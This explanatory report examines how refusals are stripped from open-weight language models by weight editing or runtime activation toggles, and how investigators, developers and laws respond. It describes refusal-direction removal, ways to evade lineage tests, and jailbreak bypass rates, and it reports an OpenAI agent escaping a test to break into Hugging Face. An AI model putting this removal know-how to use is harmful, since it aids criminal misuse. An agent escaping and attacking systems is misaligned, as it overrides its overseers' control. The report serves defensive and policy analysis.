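Here *m₁* is the similarity to the suspected parent, *m₂* is the similarity to the control, *p* is the average of the two and *T* is the number of prompts. Suppose the suspect agrees with the suspected parent on 42% of 1,000 prompts and with a control on 40%. Then z is 0.9, and chance could easily explain the difference. With a single control, z would have to exceed about 1.64 to meet the usual 5% standard. The threshold is higher with several controls.

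With 10,000 prompts, the same two percentages give a z of 2.9, which passes. But a difference of two percentage points can also arise because two developers trained on similar text. Nikolić and colleagues saw this effect when they used more prompts. The test found more true descendants but also linked more models that merely resembled each other.

The test covered more than 600 models from Hugging Face, all with 4 billion weights or fewer. Using 3,000 prompts per model, it found 80% to 90% of the true parent–child links, and 90% to 95% of the links it reported were true. When the investigator already suspected a particular parent, almost every reported link was true. The results depended heavily on the choice of controls. With only four controls picked at random, the share of reported links that were true fell to 55% in one collection of models and below 10% in the other.

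An accusation based on this test alone would therefore be wrong about once in every 10 to 20 cases. In the larger collection, 383 of the 531 models derived from another, and the error rate could be higher where that share is smaller. Nikolić and colleagues also assumed that nobody had altered a model's answers to escape the test.

A permanent edit changes most ordinary answers only slightly, so the test should usually connect an edited model to its parent. It should also correctly identify the original model behind a service that uses a runtime toggle. Neither result shows whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

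Merged models need a different approach because they have more than one parent. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that looks for a model with unusually high similarity, sets it aside and searches again until none stands out. The resulting list includes all the true relatives with a chosen level of confidence, such as 95%.

### Lineage tests that use the weights

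An investigator who has both checkpoints can get much stronger evidence. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of small computing units, in an arbitrary order that depends on the random numbers used to start training. Further training changes the units but normally leaves them in the same order. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses this order to test whether two models share a starting point.

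The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. If the models are related, unit 1 tends to pair with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on, whereas the pairing is random if they are unrelated. With 10 units, the probability that all of them line up by chance is about 1 in 3.6 million, and real layers have thousands of units.

Twenty-one models with the same design as Llama 7B formed 210 possible pairs, of which 69 were related. The test identified all 69, with probabilities of a chance result too small for an ordinary computer to represent. One of these models was trained further on 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used to train its parent. Raw differences in next-token predictions were a much poorer guide to whether models were related. By that measure, a descendant of Llama 2 was further from Llama 2 than the first Llama was, although Meta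 had trained the first Llama separately.

Someone could defeat the test by shuffling the model's units in a way that leaves its answers unchanged. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues therefore built a second test, which compares two sets of values in each layer that must be shuffled the same way for the model to keep working. This test also separated the 69 related pairs from the other 141, and it still worked when the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch. It lacks the first test's mathematical guarantee about false alarms, although its results for unrelated pairs looked like chance.

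Neither test distinguishes a parent and child from two models with a common ancestor. After a full permanent edit, however, an investigator can tell which file came first, because the projection removes every component along the chosen direction from the edited matrices, while the original matrices still have one.

An investigator can also work out which direction was removed from an edited checkpoint, which gives a clue about who edited it. If that direction closely matches one in a published vector file, the checkpoint and the file may have a common source. But two people working independently with the same tool and example texts on the same model will get nearly the same direction, so a match is weak evidence against any one person.

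### What a signature proves

A developer can sign its checkpoints so that people can recognise them. The developer keeps a secret number, called a private key, and publishes a matching public key. It calculates the checkpoint's checksum and uses the private key to turn that checksum into a signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature belongs to the file.

A toy version of the RSA method uses the public numbers 33 and 3 and the private number 7. If the checksum is 4, the developer calculates 4⁷ = 16,384 and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. A user calculates 16³ = 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the checksum. If someone edits the weights and the checksum becomes 5, the signature still gives 4, so the check fails. Anyone could work out the private number from the public ones in this example, but real keys have hundreds of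 digits, so nobody can practically do this.

A valid signature proves that someone with the developer's private key signed exactly these weights. If a user has the developer's genuine public key and nobody has stolen the private one, the user can download a checkpoint from an unfamiliar site and be confident that nobody has edited it since it was signed.

A signature does not prove that a model is safe, because a developer can sign a model that never had refusals, and an editor can sign an edited checkpoint with their own key. The editor's signature could help an investigator by linking all the files signed with that key, though it would not necessarily reveal the editor's name.

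A missing or broken signature proves little. An editor can leave the developer's signature out. Compressing a model also breaks the signature, so the many people who publish compressed copies would have to sign their own versions, and users would have to decide whether to trust each publisher.

With a runtime toggle, the signature remains valid while the model answers harmful requests. The engine loads the developer's weights, confirms the signature and then subtracts the refusal direction from the activations. A company could truthfully tell customers that it runs authenticated weights while suppressing refusals, which would mislead customers who took the signature as proof of safety.

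A company can extend the same protection to the engine, its settings and any vector files, so that its servers load only signed software. This would make it harder for an intruder to install a toggle. The company itself could still approve one, and someone who runs a model at home can turn off any such check.

### Four steps from an output to a person

Suppose the police have a fraudulent email and suspect that a language model wrote it. To attribute the misuse fully, they would have to establish which model produced the text, whether and how someone removed its refusals, who published the edited file or the tool, and who used it. Evidence for one of these may not help establish the others. For example, a suspect may confess to sending the email without knowing who edited the model.

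The first step is hard even when the victim has technical expertise. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems. The company disclosed the attack on 16 July but did not yet know which language model the agent had used (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). Five days later, OpenAI acknowledged that the agent was its own and had escaped during a test. OpenAI had been evaluating two models, one of them unreleased (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*). A criminal who runs an open-weight model has no reason to come forward as OpenAI did.

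Lineage tests that use a model's answers don't help with a finished email, because they require the investigator to send the model new prompts. A watermark, a hidden pattern in the choice of words, could identify the source of a finished text. But the software that picks the words normally adds the watermark, and the user of an open-weight model can run software that doesn't. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues cite work in which models learned to add a watermark themselves, but the watermark did not survive further training well.

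### Why more text does not separate the two methods

For the second step, investigators can weigh the evidence with a rule from probability theory:

odds after reading the text = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the text under one explanation divided by its probability under the other. Suppose the police start with an 80% chance that the offender used a permanent edit rather than a runtime toggle, or odds of 4 to 1. A full edit and a full toggle that remove the same direction give every possible answer the same probability. If the edited model had a 0.0003 chance of writing this exact email, so did the model with the toggle. The likelihood ratio is 0.0003 / 0.0003 = 1, so the odds stay at 4 to 1.

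More emails would not help, because each would multiply the odds by 1. A better writing expert or a more sensitive statistical test would not help either, because the two methods leave no difference in the text to find.

The text can also help show whether the model had its usual refusals. If the original model would comply with such a request 5% of the time and an altered one 90% of the time, a compliant answer has a likelihood ratio of 18 in favour of alteration. This would raise a 50% prior probability of alteration to 95%. But if the offender might have used a jailbreak that works on the original 60% of the time, the ratio falls to 1.5 and the probability rises only to 60%.

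The starting figure of 80% is invented, and a realistic one would be hard to find without a count of how often people remove safeguards at run time. An investigator who relied on public counts of edited checkpoints could overestimate the chance that the weights were permanently edited, and examining more of the model's output would not correct the mistake.

### When other evidence separates them

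The argument holds only if both methods remove the same direction everywhere, and a conditional toggle does not. Suppose the police recover a long conversation in which the model helped with fraud but refused requests on all other subjects as firmly as the original would. If this pattern is eight times as likely with a toggle as with an edit, the odds of an edit to a toggle change from 80:20 to 80:160, which makes a toggle 67% likely. But further training can also produce selective refusals, and a victim who receives only the email can't see what the model refused.

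A partial edit can also produce text that differs from a full toggle's. An investigator with the prompt, the full answer and a copy of the suspected checkpoint could calculate each word's probability under both. If the partial edit made the words 2% more probable on average, 200 words would give a likelihood ratio of about 1.02²⁰⁰, or 52. But an operator could make the same partial change at run time, so the text would be evidence of how much of the direction someone removed, and from which parts of the model, but not of whether they saved the change in a checkpoint.

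A seized computer is much better evidence. Suppose investigators would find an edited checkpoint on 95% of the machines of people who used one and on 5% of the machines of people who used a toggle. Finding one then has a likelihood ratio of 19, which raises the odds that the offender used an edited checkpoint from 4:1 to 76:1. A vector file and an engine set to load it would be evidence of a toggle instead. Someone who experiments with models may have both, so investigators would also need records of what the engine was running when the offender wrote the email. A toggle is easier to remove before a search, because deleting half a megabyte leaves an ordinary model and engine.

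Download records can help in the same way. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Hugging Face counts at most one download per user per model per day, so it can somehow tell users apart. If it kept records of each user's downloads and a court ordered it to hand them over, they might show that a suspect had downloaded an edited checkpoint. A record of downloading the original model would not distinguish the suspect from ordinary users, and a vector file might have arrived in a private message.

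An investigator might also have to ask several hosts for records. Lin and colleagues found about a third of the models in their Hugging Face collection (3,826) on five other platforms, mostly OpenCSG and ModelScope. A suspect with no record at Hugging Face could have downloaded the same edited checkpoint from one of those platforms.

If a company ran the model, its records could show the method and the customer. Lin and colleagues had no such records when they tried to identify the models behind 188 uncensored web applications. They succeeded for 65 of the applications by examining settings pages, users' discussions and network traffic. They relied on what the operators had revealed, deliberately or not, rather than trying to recognise a model by its prose.

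### Finding the publisher and the user

The third step is easier for a permanent edit, because a published checkpoint is usually tied to an account. The host may know the account's email address or network address even if the public page shows only a nickname. The account might belong to someone who only compressed the model, so the investigator may have to trace the model's lineage back to the person who edited it.

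A toggle can involve three parties: the developer of the checkpoint, the author of the engine and the person who made the vector file. The first two are often easy to identify, but they may have supplied only a model that refuses normally and general-purpose software. The maker of the vector file may be unknown, or may be the user. If someone used DwarfStar to suppress refusals, for example, knowing that antirez wrote the engine would not reveal who made the vector file.

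Tracing a misuse to a person depends on whether the offender used a service or a private machine. It makes little difference whether the safeguards were removed by editing the weights or by making changes at run time. A service may have accounts, payment records and logs. For a private machine, investigators have to rely on the device itself, the offender's messages, the movement of money or a confession.

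| Step | Permanent edit | Runtime toggle |
|---|---|---|
| Which model produced the output | Finished text rarely settles it; lineage tests can help if investigators can question the model or examine its weights | The same, and a successful test leads to the original model |
| Whether and how someone removed the refusals | Comparison of the checkpoint with the original | The vector file, engine settings or engine code, if they still exist |
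| Who published the file or tool | The host's account records, or a signature if the editor used one | Possibly three different publishers, or a user who made the vector file privately |
| Who used it | Service accounts, payments, messages or a seized device | The same |

### Evidence of criminal and extremist use

Lin and colleagues published one of the largest studies of uncensored models in criminal settings. They collected 17,104 models from Hugging Face, using search terms, the names of well-known models and lists from other websites. Many had incomplete descriptions, so the researchers built a network linking each model to its training data and the models it was derived from. They labelled 1,218 models as uncensored and 1,218 as moderated, then trained a program to classify the rest from their descriptions and connections. By July 2025, it had identified 11,598 uncensored models.

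The researchers tested 84 of these with 55 harmful prompts each. On average, 69% of their answers contained no stock refusal phrase, compared with 23% of answers from 22 moderated models. The program's labels therefore correspond to a real difference in behaviour, although an answer without a refusal phrase is not necessarily harmful.

Lin and colleagues define "uncensored" much more broadly than "stripped of refusals". The most downloaded model on their list, with about 20 million downloads, is a Mistral base model that never had a moderation mechanism. They identified only 548 of the 11,598 models as products of abliteration. That is probably an undercount, because 8,647 others were compressed versions, some of which may be copies of abliterated models.

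They also looked for people using the models. Of the 65 web applications whose models they could identify, 52 used at least one from the list. The most common purpose was role-play with sexual or other adult themes (37 applications), and 10 applications offered help with hacking or malicious code. On GitHub, they found 229 applications that used such models, most of which appeared harmless. The researchers classed 14 as malicious, 11 for adult role-play, including one that imitated Hitler's speech, and 3 for adult storytelling.

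The study found 32 relevant listings on three underground forums. Twenty advertised applications, and in the other 12 experienced users explained how to build private alternatives to paid criminal services. The listings are direct evidence that criminals are interested in uncensored models, but they don't show how many crimes were committed. The study's definition of malicious services is also broad enough to include sexual content that may be legal, although some of the role-play involved child sexual abuse.

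NPR reported two more specific cases in May 2026. The Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit organisation, found a message in a chat room for Islamic State supporters in which someone claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research the explosives needed to destroy a building in the United States. Alice, an AI security company, found an exchange on a cybercrime forum in which a user who wanted to make scam calls asked how to get past a model's safeguards, and another recommended a tool that automates the permanent edit.

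Both cases are known because people wrote about what they were doing where researchers could read it. In the first, the message does not identify the model, the method or the publisher, and its claim may be false. In the second, NPR reports the recommendation but not whether the user followed it. This kind of evidence would miss people who keep quiet about using such models.

None of this supports a comparison between the two methods. Lin and colleagues searched for models, so they could not have found a run-time change applied to an ordinary checkpoint. The people in NPR's first case might have used either method, or a model that was never trained to refuse.

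### The dispute over missing attacks

GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, became a test case for how much can be inferred from an absence of reported attacks. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) warned in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model's weak safeguards significantly increased the capabilities available to malicious actors. They work for Anthropic, which sells competing models.

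A week later, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that more than a month had passed since the release with "little public evidence that much has changed". He added that critics of open models had in effect predicted unprecedented damage and would probably be proved wrong. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), a Spanish-language article about the dispute, makes the narrower claim that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model.

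Blanco also gives the main objection, that an attack can happen without anyone connecting it to a particular model. The developer of a closed model can search its logs for attackers, but Z.ai has no logs of what people do with GLM-5.3 on their own machines. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says more generally in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that open weights rule out many of the measures that developers of closed models use to detect and disrupt misuse.

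The lack of a public attribution is stronger evidence against serious attacks with GLM-5.3 if such attacks were likely to be publicly traced to the model. Suppose the probability that they had happened was 50% before considering this evidence. If they had only a 10% chance of being publicly traced to the model by early October, the lack of an attribution lowers that probability to 47%. If they had an 80% chance, it lowers the probability to 17%. The missing logs are a reason to think that the true chance of tracing was low, although nobody has measured it.

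The same problem affects comparisons between open and closed models. Blanco reports Lambert's argument that most publicly known attacks involving AI are attributed to closed models. Suppose criminals carried out 100 attacks with each kind of model, and investigators traced 30 of the attacks with closed models but only 2 of those with open ones. Closed models would then account for 94% of the known attacks but only half of all the attacks.

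This objection applies less to Lambert's broader claim. If GLM-5.3 had caused widespread failures of banks or hospitals, people would have noticed them even without knowing which model was responsible. The lack of visible damage was therefore reasonable evidence against the most alarming predictions, but much weaker evidence against a moderate number of additional attacks.

After a wave of disclosures of critical software vulnerabilities and a rise in reported hacks later in October, Lambert (2026) revisited his earlier post in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. He largely stood by it but said he was nervous about it and doubted that "fine" was the right word for the disruption ahead. He also pointed out that finding a vulnerability is only one step in an attack. The research group Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from the computers of people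 who opened it in Firefox, but a criminal would still have to get victims to visit the page.

Without the missing logs, it is as hard to attribute the rise in hacks to GLM-5.3 as to rule the model out. Even a confirmed attack with GLM-5.3 would not prove that somebody had removed its refusals, because Fasano and colleagues also got past its safeguards with simple techniques that left the weights unchanged. To find out whether an attacker had used a prompt, an edited checkpoint or a runtime toggle, investigators would need the attacker's machine or the records of whoever ran the model.

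## What model developers can decide before release

A developer makes its main choices before publishing a model's weights. It decides what to teach the model, how to test it, and whether and when to let others download it.

### The case for judging a model without its refusals

The usual argument is that developers should judge a release by what the model can do without refusals. People can remove the refusals by editing the weights or by changing the activations at run time, and the developer cannot recall the weights once they are released.

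The evidence that people can remove refusals is strong but not uniform. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that removal worked less reliably in models that reason before answering, and often made their reasoning worse. A developer can't rely on either problem as a safeguard, because further training can also remove refusals, and a model that still refuses three requests in ten gives little protection. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) concludes that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get round its safeguards, however well these resist jailbreak prompts.

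The claim that developers cannot recall released weights is even better supported. noze's *GLM-5.3: the weights, the licence and the benchmark method* (2026) counted 74,544 downloads of one set of converted copies five days after the model became public. An old model does become less dangerous as defenders fix the flaws it could exploit and stronger models appear, but the developer cannot control how quickly that happens.

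The conclusion also assumes that people who would cause serious harm would take the trouble to remove the refusals, and it leaves out the benefits of release. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's models after American models had declined to help. A developer therefore needs to know before release what a model can do without refusals, but that alone doesn't determine whether to release it.

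### How far effort deters people

Most users never change a default setting, and some people who intend harm give up when a model refuses. The census by 10a Labs supports this, since the number of applications built on modified models seemed to depend on how easily programmers could install those models. Hardware is another obstacle. GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 GB of memory even when compressed, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3: offene Gewichte, 217 GB Minimum* (2026), and few people own a machine with that much.

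How much refusal training helps depends on the kind of harm. Suppose 1,000 people would misuse a model if it answered them, and 95% of them give up when it refuses, leaving 50. If each would have run a scam that cost its victims $10,000, the refusals cut the damage from $10 million to $500,000. That reduction would justify the cost of refusal training many times over.

Now suppose the harm is a single catastrophic attack, and each person has a 1% chance of succeeding. With 50 people left, the chance of at least one success is:

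1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.39, or 39%

If all 1,000 had persisted, at least one success would have been almost certain, so the refusals still help, but the remaining risk is not acceptable. The 50 who persist are also likely to be more skilled than those who gave up. If each has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to 92%. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones, but the objection about effort is stronger for common, limited harms than for rare, extreme ones.

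The effort needed to use a model without its safeguards can also fall after release, when the developer can no longer reconsider. Three days after the GLM-5.3 weights appeared, a start-up was selling access to an edited version, and its customers didn't need 217 GB of memory or any technical skill. Running costs also matter, and Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) put the cost of running the previous version, GLM-5.2, at roughly half that of comparable American models.

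A writer for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, concludes instead from the same facts that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle", so governments should put less effort into guardrails and more into securing computer systems. This may well be right over a period of years. But systems take time to secure, so even people who accept this view have reason to care how soon a developer publishes a capable model and how much warning defenders get.

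### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data to try to limit what a model can reveal if someone removes its refusals. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some of them on data without text related to biological threats. The filtered models showed much less knowledge of the subject, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

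Models trained on filtered data substantially resisted attempts to teach them what they had missed, which used up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. By this measure, filtering did more than ten times as well as existing protections that developers add after the main training.

Filtering training data protects equally against permanent weight edits and run-time changes, because neither can supply a fact that the model never learned. It is also the only protection discussed here that would still be useful if the model stopped refusing requests altogether.

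O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on filtered data could still use the missing material when it appeared in the prompt, for example through a search tool. This is the main weakness of filtering, which therefore helps most with knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere.

It also suits biology better than hacking. A model that can find and repair software flaws has much of what it needs to exploit them, so a developer can't just delete the dangerous part. Much of GLM-5.3's skill came from practice. Axios reports that Z.ai trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it work on cyber tasks in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that the model's ability to exploit flaws grew more than the company had intended.

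For hacking, the comparable decision is which tasks to reward during training. Z.ai could have left out the cyber tasks, but the model would then have been less useful to defenders. Because the result surprised the company, it would also have had to test for hacking skills during training, while it could still change course.

### Training that resists changes to the weights

Another line of research tries to make safeguards survive further training. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, do this by simulating attackers. Their method takes the current weights θ and trains a copy on harmful material, which gives altered weights A(θ). It then adjusts θ to make this sum as small as possible:

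(harm the model can do with weights A(θ)) + (ordinary ability it has lost with weights θ)

After many rounds of training, the model should be hard to make harmful but still good at everything else. Researchers have reported safeguards that lasted through hundreds of steps of further training. However, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) cautions that such results depend heavily on how researchers run the test, and that a safeguard can easily look more durable than it is.

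If someone perfected this idea, so that any change to the weights made the model useless, it would stop the permanent edit but not the change made at run time. In the earlier toy example, replacing the matrix with an edited one would no longer work. But the engine could still compute (5, 0) from the original matrix and then subtract the component along the refusal direction to get the edited matrix's answer, (3.2, −2.4).

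Even a perfect defence against weight editing does not stop changes made at run time, because those changes leave the weights as they were. The same is true of any protection that depends on the file staying unchanged, including signatures and checksums. A developer that advertised such a defence as making its open-weight model safe would be misleading users, because the defence protects against only one of the two methods.

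A defence that makes the model refuse even when the direction is missing from its activations works against both a full runtime toggle and the matching weight edit, because the two produce the same activations. Developers are therefore better off testing a new defence against the toggle first, since success there carries over to the edit, while success against changes to the weights may not carry over to the toggle. The defence also needs a separate test against further training.

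### Spreading refusal over several directions

If a single direction controls refusal, subtracting that direction can stop the model from refusing. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) traces much of the concentration of refusal in so few directions to the way refusals begin.

Training a model to answer harmful requests with "I'm sorry" pushes its activations towards the pattern that makes the first word of that answer likely. If every refusal in the training data starts with the same word, all the pushes are in the same direction. The refusals in public collections tend to be worded alike.

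Labunets measures the concentration with a quantity called stable rank. For a table that lists the first word of each training refusal, it comes to:

stable rank = (number of refusals) / (number that start with the most common word)

If all 100 refusals in a collection start with the same word, the stable rank is 100/100 = 1. If 60 of them do, it is 100/60, or about 1.7. If five different words each start 20 refusals, it is 100/20 = 5.

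A small example shows why a higher number should help. Suppose training on "Sorry" pushes activations along (1, 0) and training on "Unfortunately" along (0, 1). If every refusal starts with "Sorry", the average push is (1, 0), and removing that direction removes the whole push. If half the refusals use each word, the average points along (0.71, 0.71). Removing this direction from (1, 0) leaves (0.5, −0.5), which still has about 71% of the original length, so more of the model's tendency to refuse survives.

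This reasoning applies most directly to the last layer, but a real model has many layers before it. Labunets proves that, under idealised conditions, each layer can change the stable rank only within limits. The limits depend on κ, which measures how unevenly the layer stretches its input in different directions. If κ = 2, one layer could change a stable rank of 5 to anything between 5/4 = 1.25 and 5 × 4 = 20. Limits this wide guarantee little after several layers, so the measurements matter more than the theorem.

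Labunets made them on OLMo 2 1B, an openly documented model with 16 layers and 2,048 numbers in each list of activations. When openings were more varied, stable ranks were higher and removing a single direction at run time suppressed refusals less effectively. By the rule above, the matching permanent edit should also work less well.

In an earlier experiment, described in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025), Abu Shairah and colleagues trained three models of up to 7 billion weights to give longer refusals that explained their reasons. A permanent edit then lowered these models' refusal rates by at most 10%, compared with 70% to 80% for ordinary versions.

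Both methods mainly change the wording of training examples, so they take little work and a developer has little reason not to try them. But the models were small, and the results cover only the removal of one direction. Neither study shows that refusals would survive a more determined effort, so a developer of a model with dangerous abilities would still need to know what the model can do when it doesn't refuse.

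### Testing the worst case

OpenAI provided an early example of such a test in August 2025, before it released gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the test. The researchers removed the model's refusals and, acting as a well-equipped attacker would, also trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they gave it tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on problems from hacking competitions.

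The resulting models scored below OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had judged below its "High" level of risk in both areas. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might have slightly increased what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to release the model.

This kind of test covers both routes, and further training as well, because the tested model has no refusals, however an attacker might remove them. But further training can also make a model more capable, which makes thorough testing more demanding. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai made GLM-5.3 entirely by further training of GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public. In two months, the score on ExploitBench, a test of building working attacks from known flaws, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. A test of GLM-5.2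 in June that only removed its refusals would have missed this potential gain. Few attackers have Z.ai's resources, but a rival company or a government might.

A weakness of OpenAI's comparison with existing models is that small increases can add up. If every developer may release a model slightly better than the best one already available, ten steps of 3 points each raise the frontier by 30 points, without anyone deciding that 30 points would be acceptable. Developers can avoid this by also setting a fixed limit, such as the risk level that OpenAI used for o3.

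Government testers have mostly tested models with their refusals in place. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers but did not test any version with the trained refusals removed, so it calls its safeguard findings a "lower bound". It sent the model 30 openly malicious requests, first unaltered and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them both times. The model never refused on 10 tasks that involved building exploits step by step with no stated malicious purpose.

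The difference may explain why The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* gives a bleaker account. It reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, which covered offensive hacking and biology with both harmless and harmful uses.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its refusals in place, which matters more in some areas than in others. The model did not refuse the exploit tasks, so removing its refusals would probably add little to its score on them. It did refuse some sensitive biology questions, so its biology results may understate its ability. An evaluator short of time could first check where a model refuses, then test an altered version only in those areas.

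### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks. The company said it wanted to test and strengthen the safeguards first because the model had become so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Meanwhile, Axios reports, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. In *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said this was the first time, to their knowledge, that a Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds.

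The tests that outsiders published came after the weights:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 and holds back the weights |
| 28 August | The weights appear on Hugging Face |
| 31 August | A start-up begins selling access to an edited version |
| 17 September | CAISI publishes its assessment |
| 29 September | Researchers at Anthropic publish theirs |
| 29 October | The press reports tests by the security firm Irregular |

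CAISI found that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano and colleagues compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced about five months earlier and offered only to selected defenders. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts to build an exploit, versus 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but figures from other sources support the same conclusion. Z.ai reported an ExploitBench score of 54.4% for GLM-5.3, and CAISI measured 57.2% for Mythos Preview in July. The two set-ups differed somewhat, since CAISI's score for GLM-5.2 was 3 points lower than Z.ai's. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in Irregular's tests, the best result the firm had recorded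 for an openly available model.

Fasano and colleagues also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked on safeguarded Claude models. This comparison reflects what an attacker would face in practice, but it is less useful for judging how well each company trained its models to refuse, because Anthropic can also put filters around the models it hosts.

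The high bypass rate matters less to the release decision than it seems to. Even if Z.ai had trained refusals that withstood all of these techniques, people could still have edited the weights or suppressed the refusals at run time, and edited copies did appear on hosting sites. Better refusals would have stopped some casual users. The exploit results are a better guide to the risk because they measure abilities that the model keeps when its refusals are gone.

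### What two weeks could achieve

Z.ai described three layers of protection: systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training comes with the weights, and it can be undone by editing the weights or by making changes at run time. Two more weeks of work on safeguards could therefore improve Z.ai's own service a good deal but the downloadable model only a little. The company seems to have understood this, since Axios reports that it acknowledged it would not be able to control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

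The delay could do more for defenders. Z.ai says its GLM models have found over 2,400 security flaws, more than 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, including some in the Linux kernel. Partners with early access could look for flaws in their own systems before attackers had the same tool. But someone then has to write a fix for each flaw, and everyone affected has to install it. Google's Project Zero, which searches for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days for a fix before it publishes the details, more than six times the 14-day delay.

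Defenders' head start came mostly from the lag between closed and open-weight models, and Z.ai's delay added only about half a month. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds that GLM-5.3 performed about as well as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. During these months, some defenders could use restricted closed models, and Anthropic says they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software with Mythos Preview.

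The weeks before the weights are published are also the last chance for outsiders to test a model while the developer can still change its plans. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, launched its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) presents a joint evaluation from this period. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Kimi K3 failed to run code of its choice, the most serious outcome, on any of 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the most capable closed models did so on an average of 20 with their safeguards off.

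CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 appeared 20 days after the weights were released. Z.ai's partners may have tested the model earlier, but the company had announced at the outset how long it would delay the release, and there was no published standard for which test results would lead it to withhold the weights. A delay without such a standard can still help defenders prepare, but it is of little use as a test of whether to release the model, because no result is known to lead to a different decision.

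Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence, but its Hugging Face page for GLM-5.3 lists the company's own licence. A licence may give a developer grounds to act against a company that openly sells an edited version, but it will do little to stop a criminal who runs a copy on a private machine.

### What the law asks of developers

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The law lets developers choose how to test, so it does not require them to test open-weight models with refusals removed. If a developer promised in its framework to test every open-weight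 model this way, the state could fine it for breaking the promise.

SB 53 also requires developers to report certain incidents, including unauthorised modification of a model's weights that results in death or injury. This category fits the theft of a closed model better than either method of removing refusals, because a runtime change modifies no weights and an open-weight model's licence may well authorise editing them. If the harm were large enough to count as a catastrophe, the developer would have to report it for that reason instead, provided it learned which model was involved.

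New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), the law also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 came closer to addressing removed safeguards. It would have required developers to describe how they tested whether someone could increase the risk of critical harm by modifying a model or combining it with other software. Modification would have covered edited weights, and combination with other software would have covered changes made at run time. Legislators later agreed to amendments that brought the law closer to California's.

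Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor might well ask a company that publishes weights why it tests its models only with the refusals in place, but none of the three state laws requires a test without them.

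In early December 2026, Congress was considering three major AI proposals, none of which had become law. The AI policy publication Transformer compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

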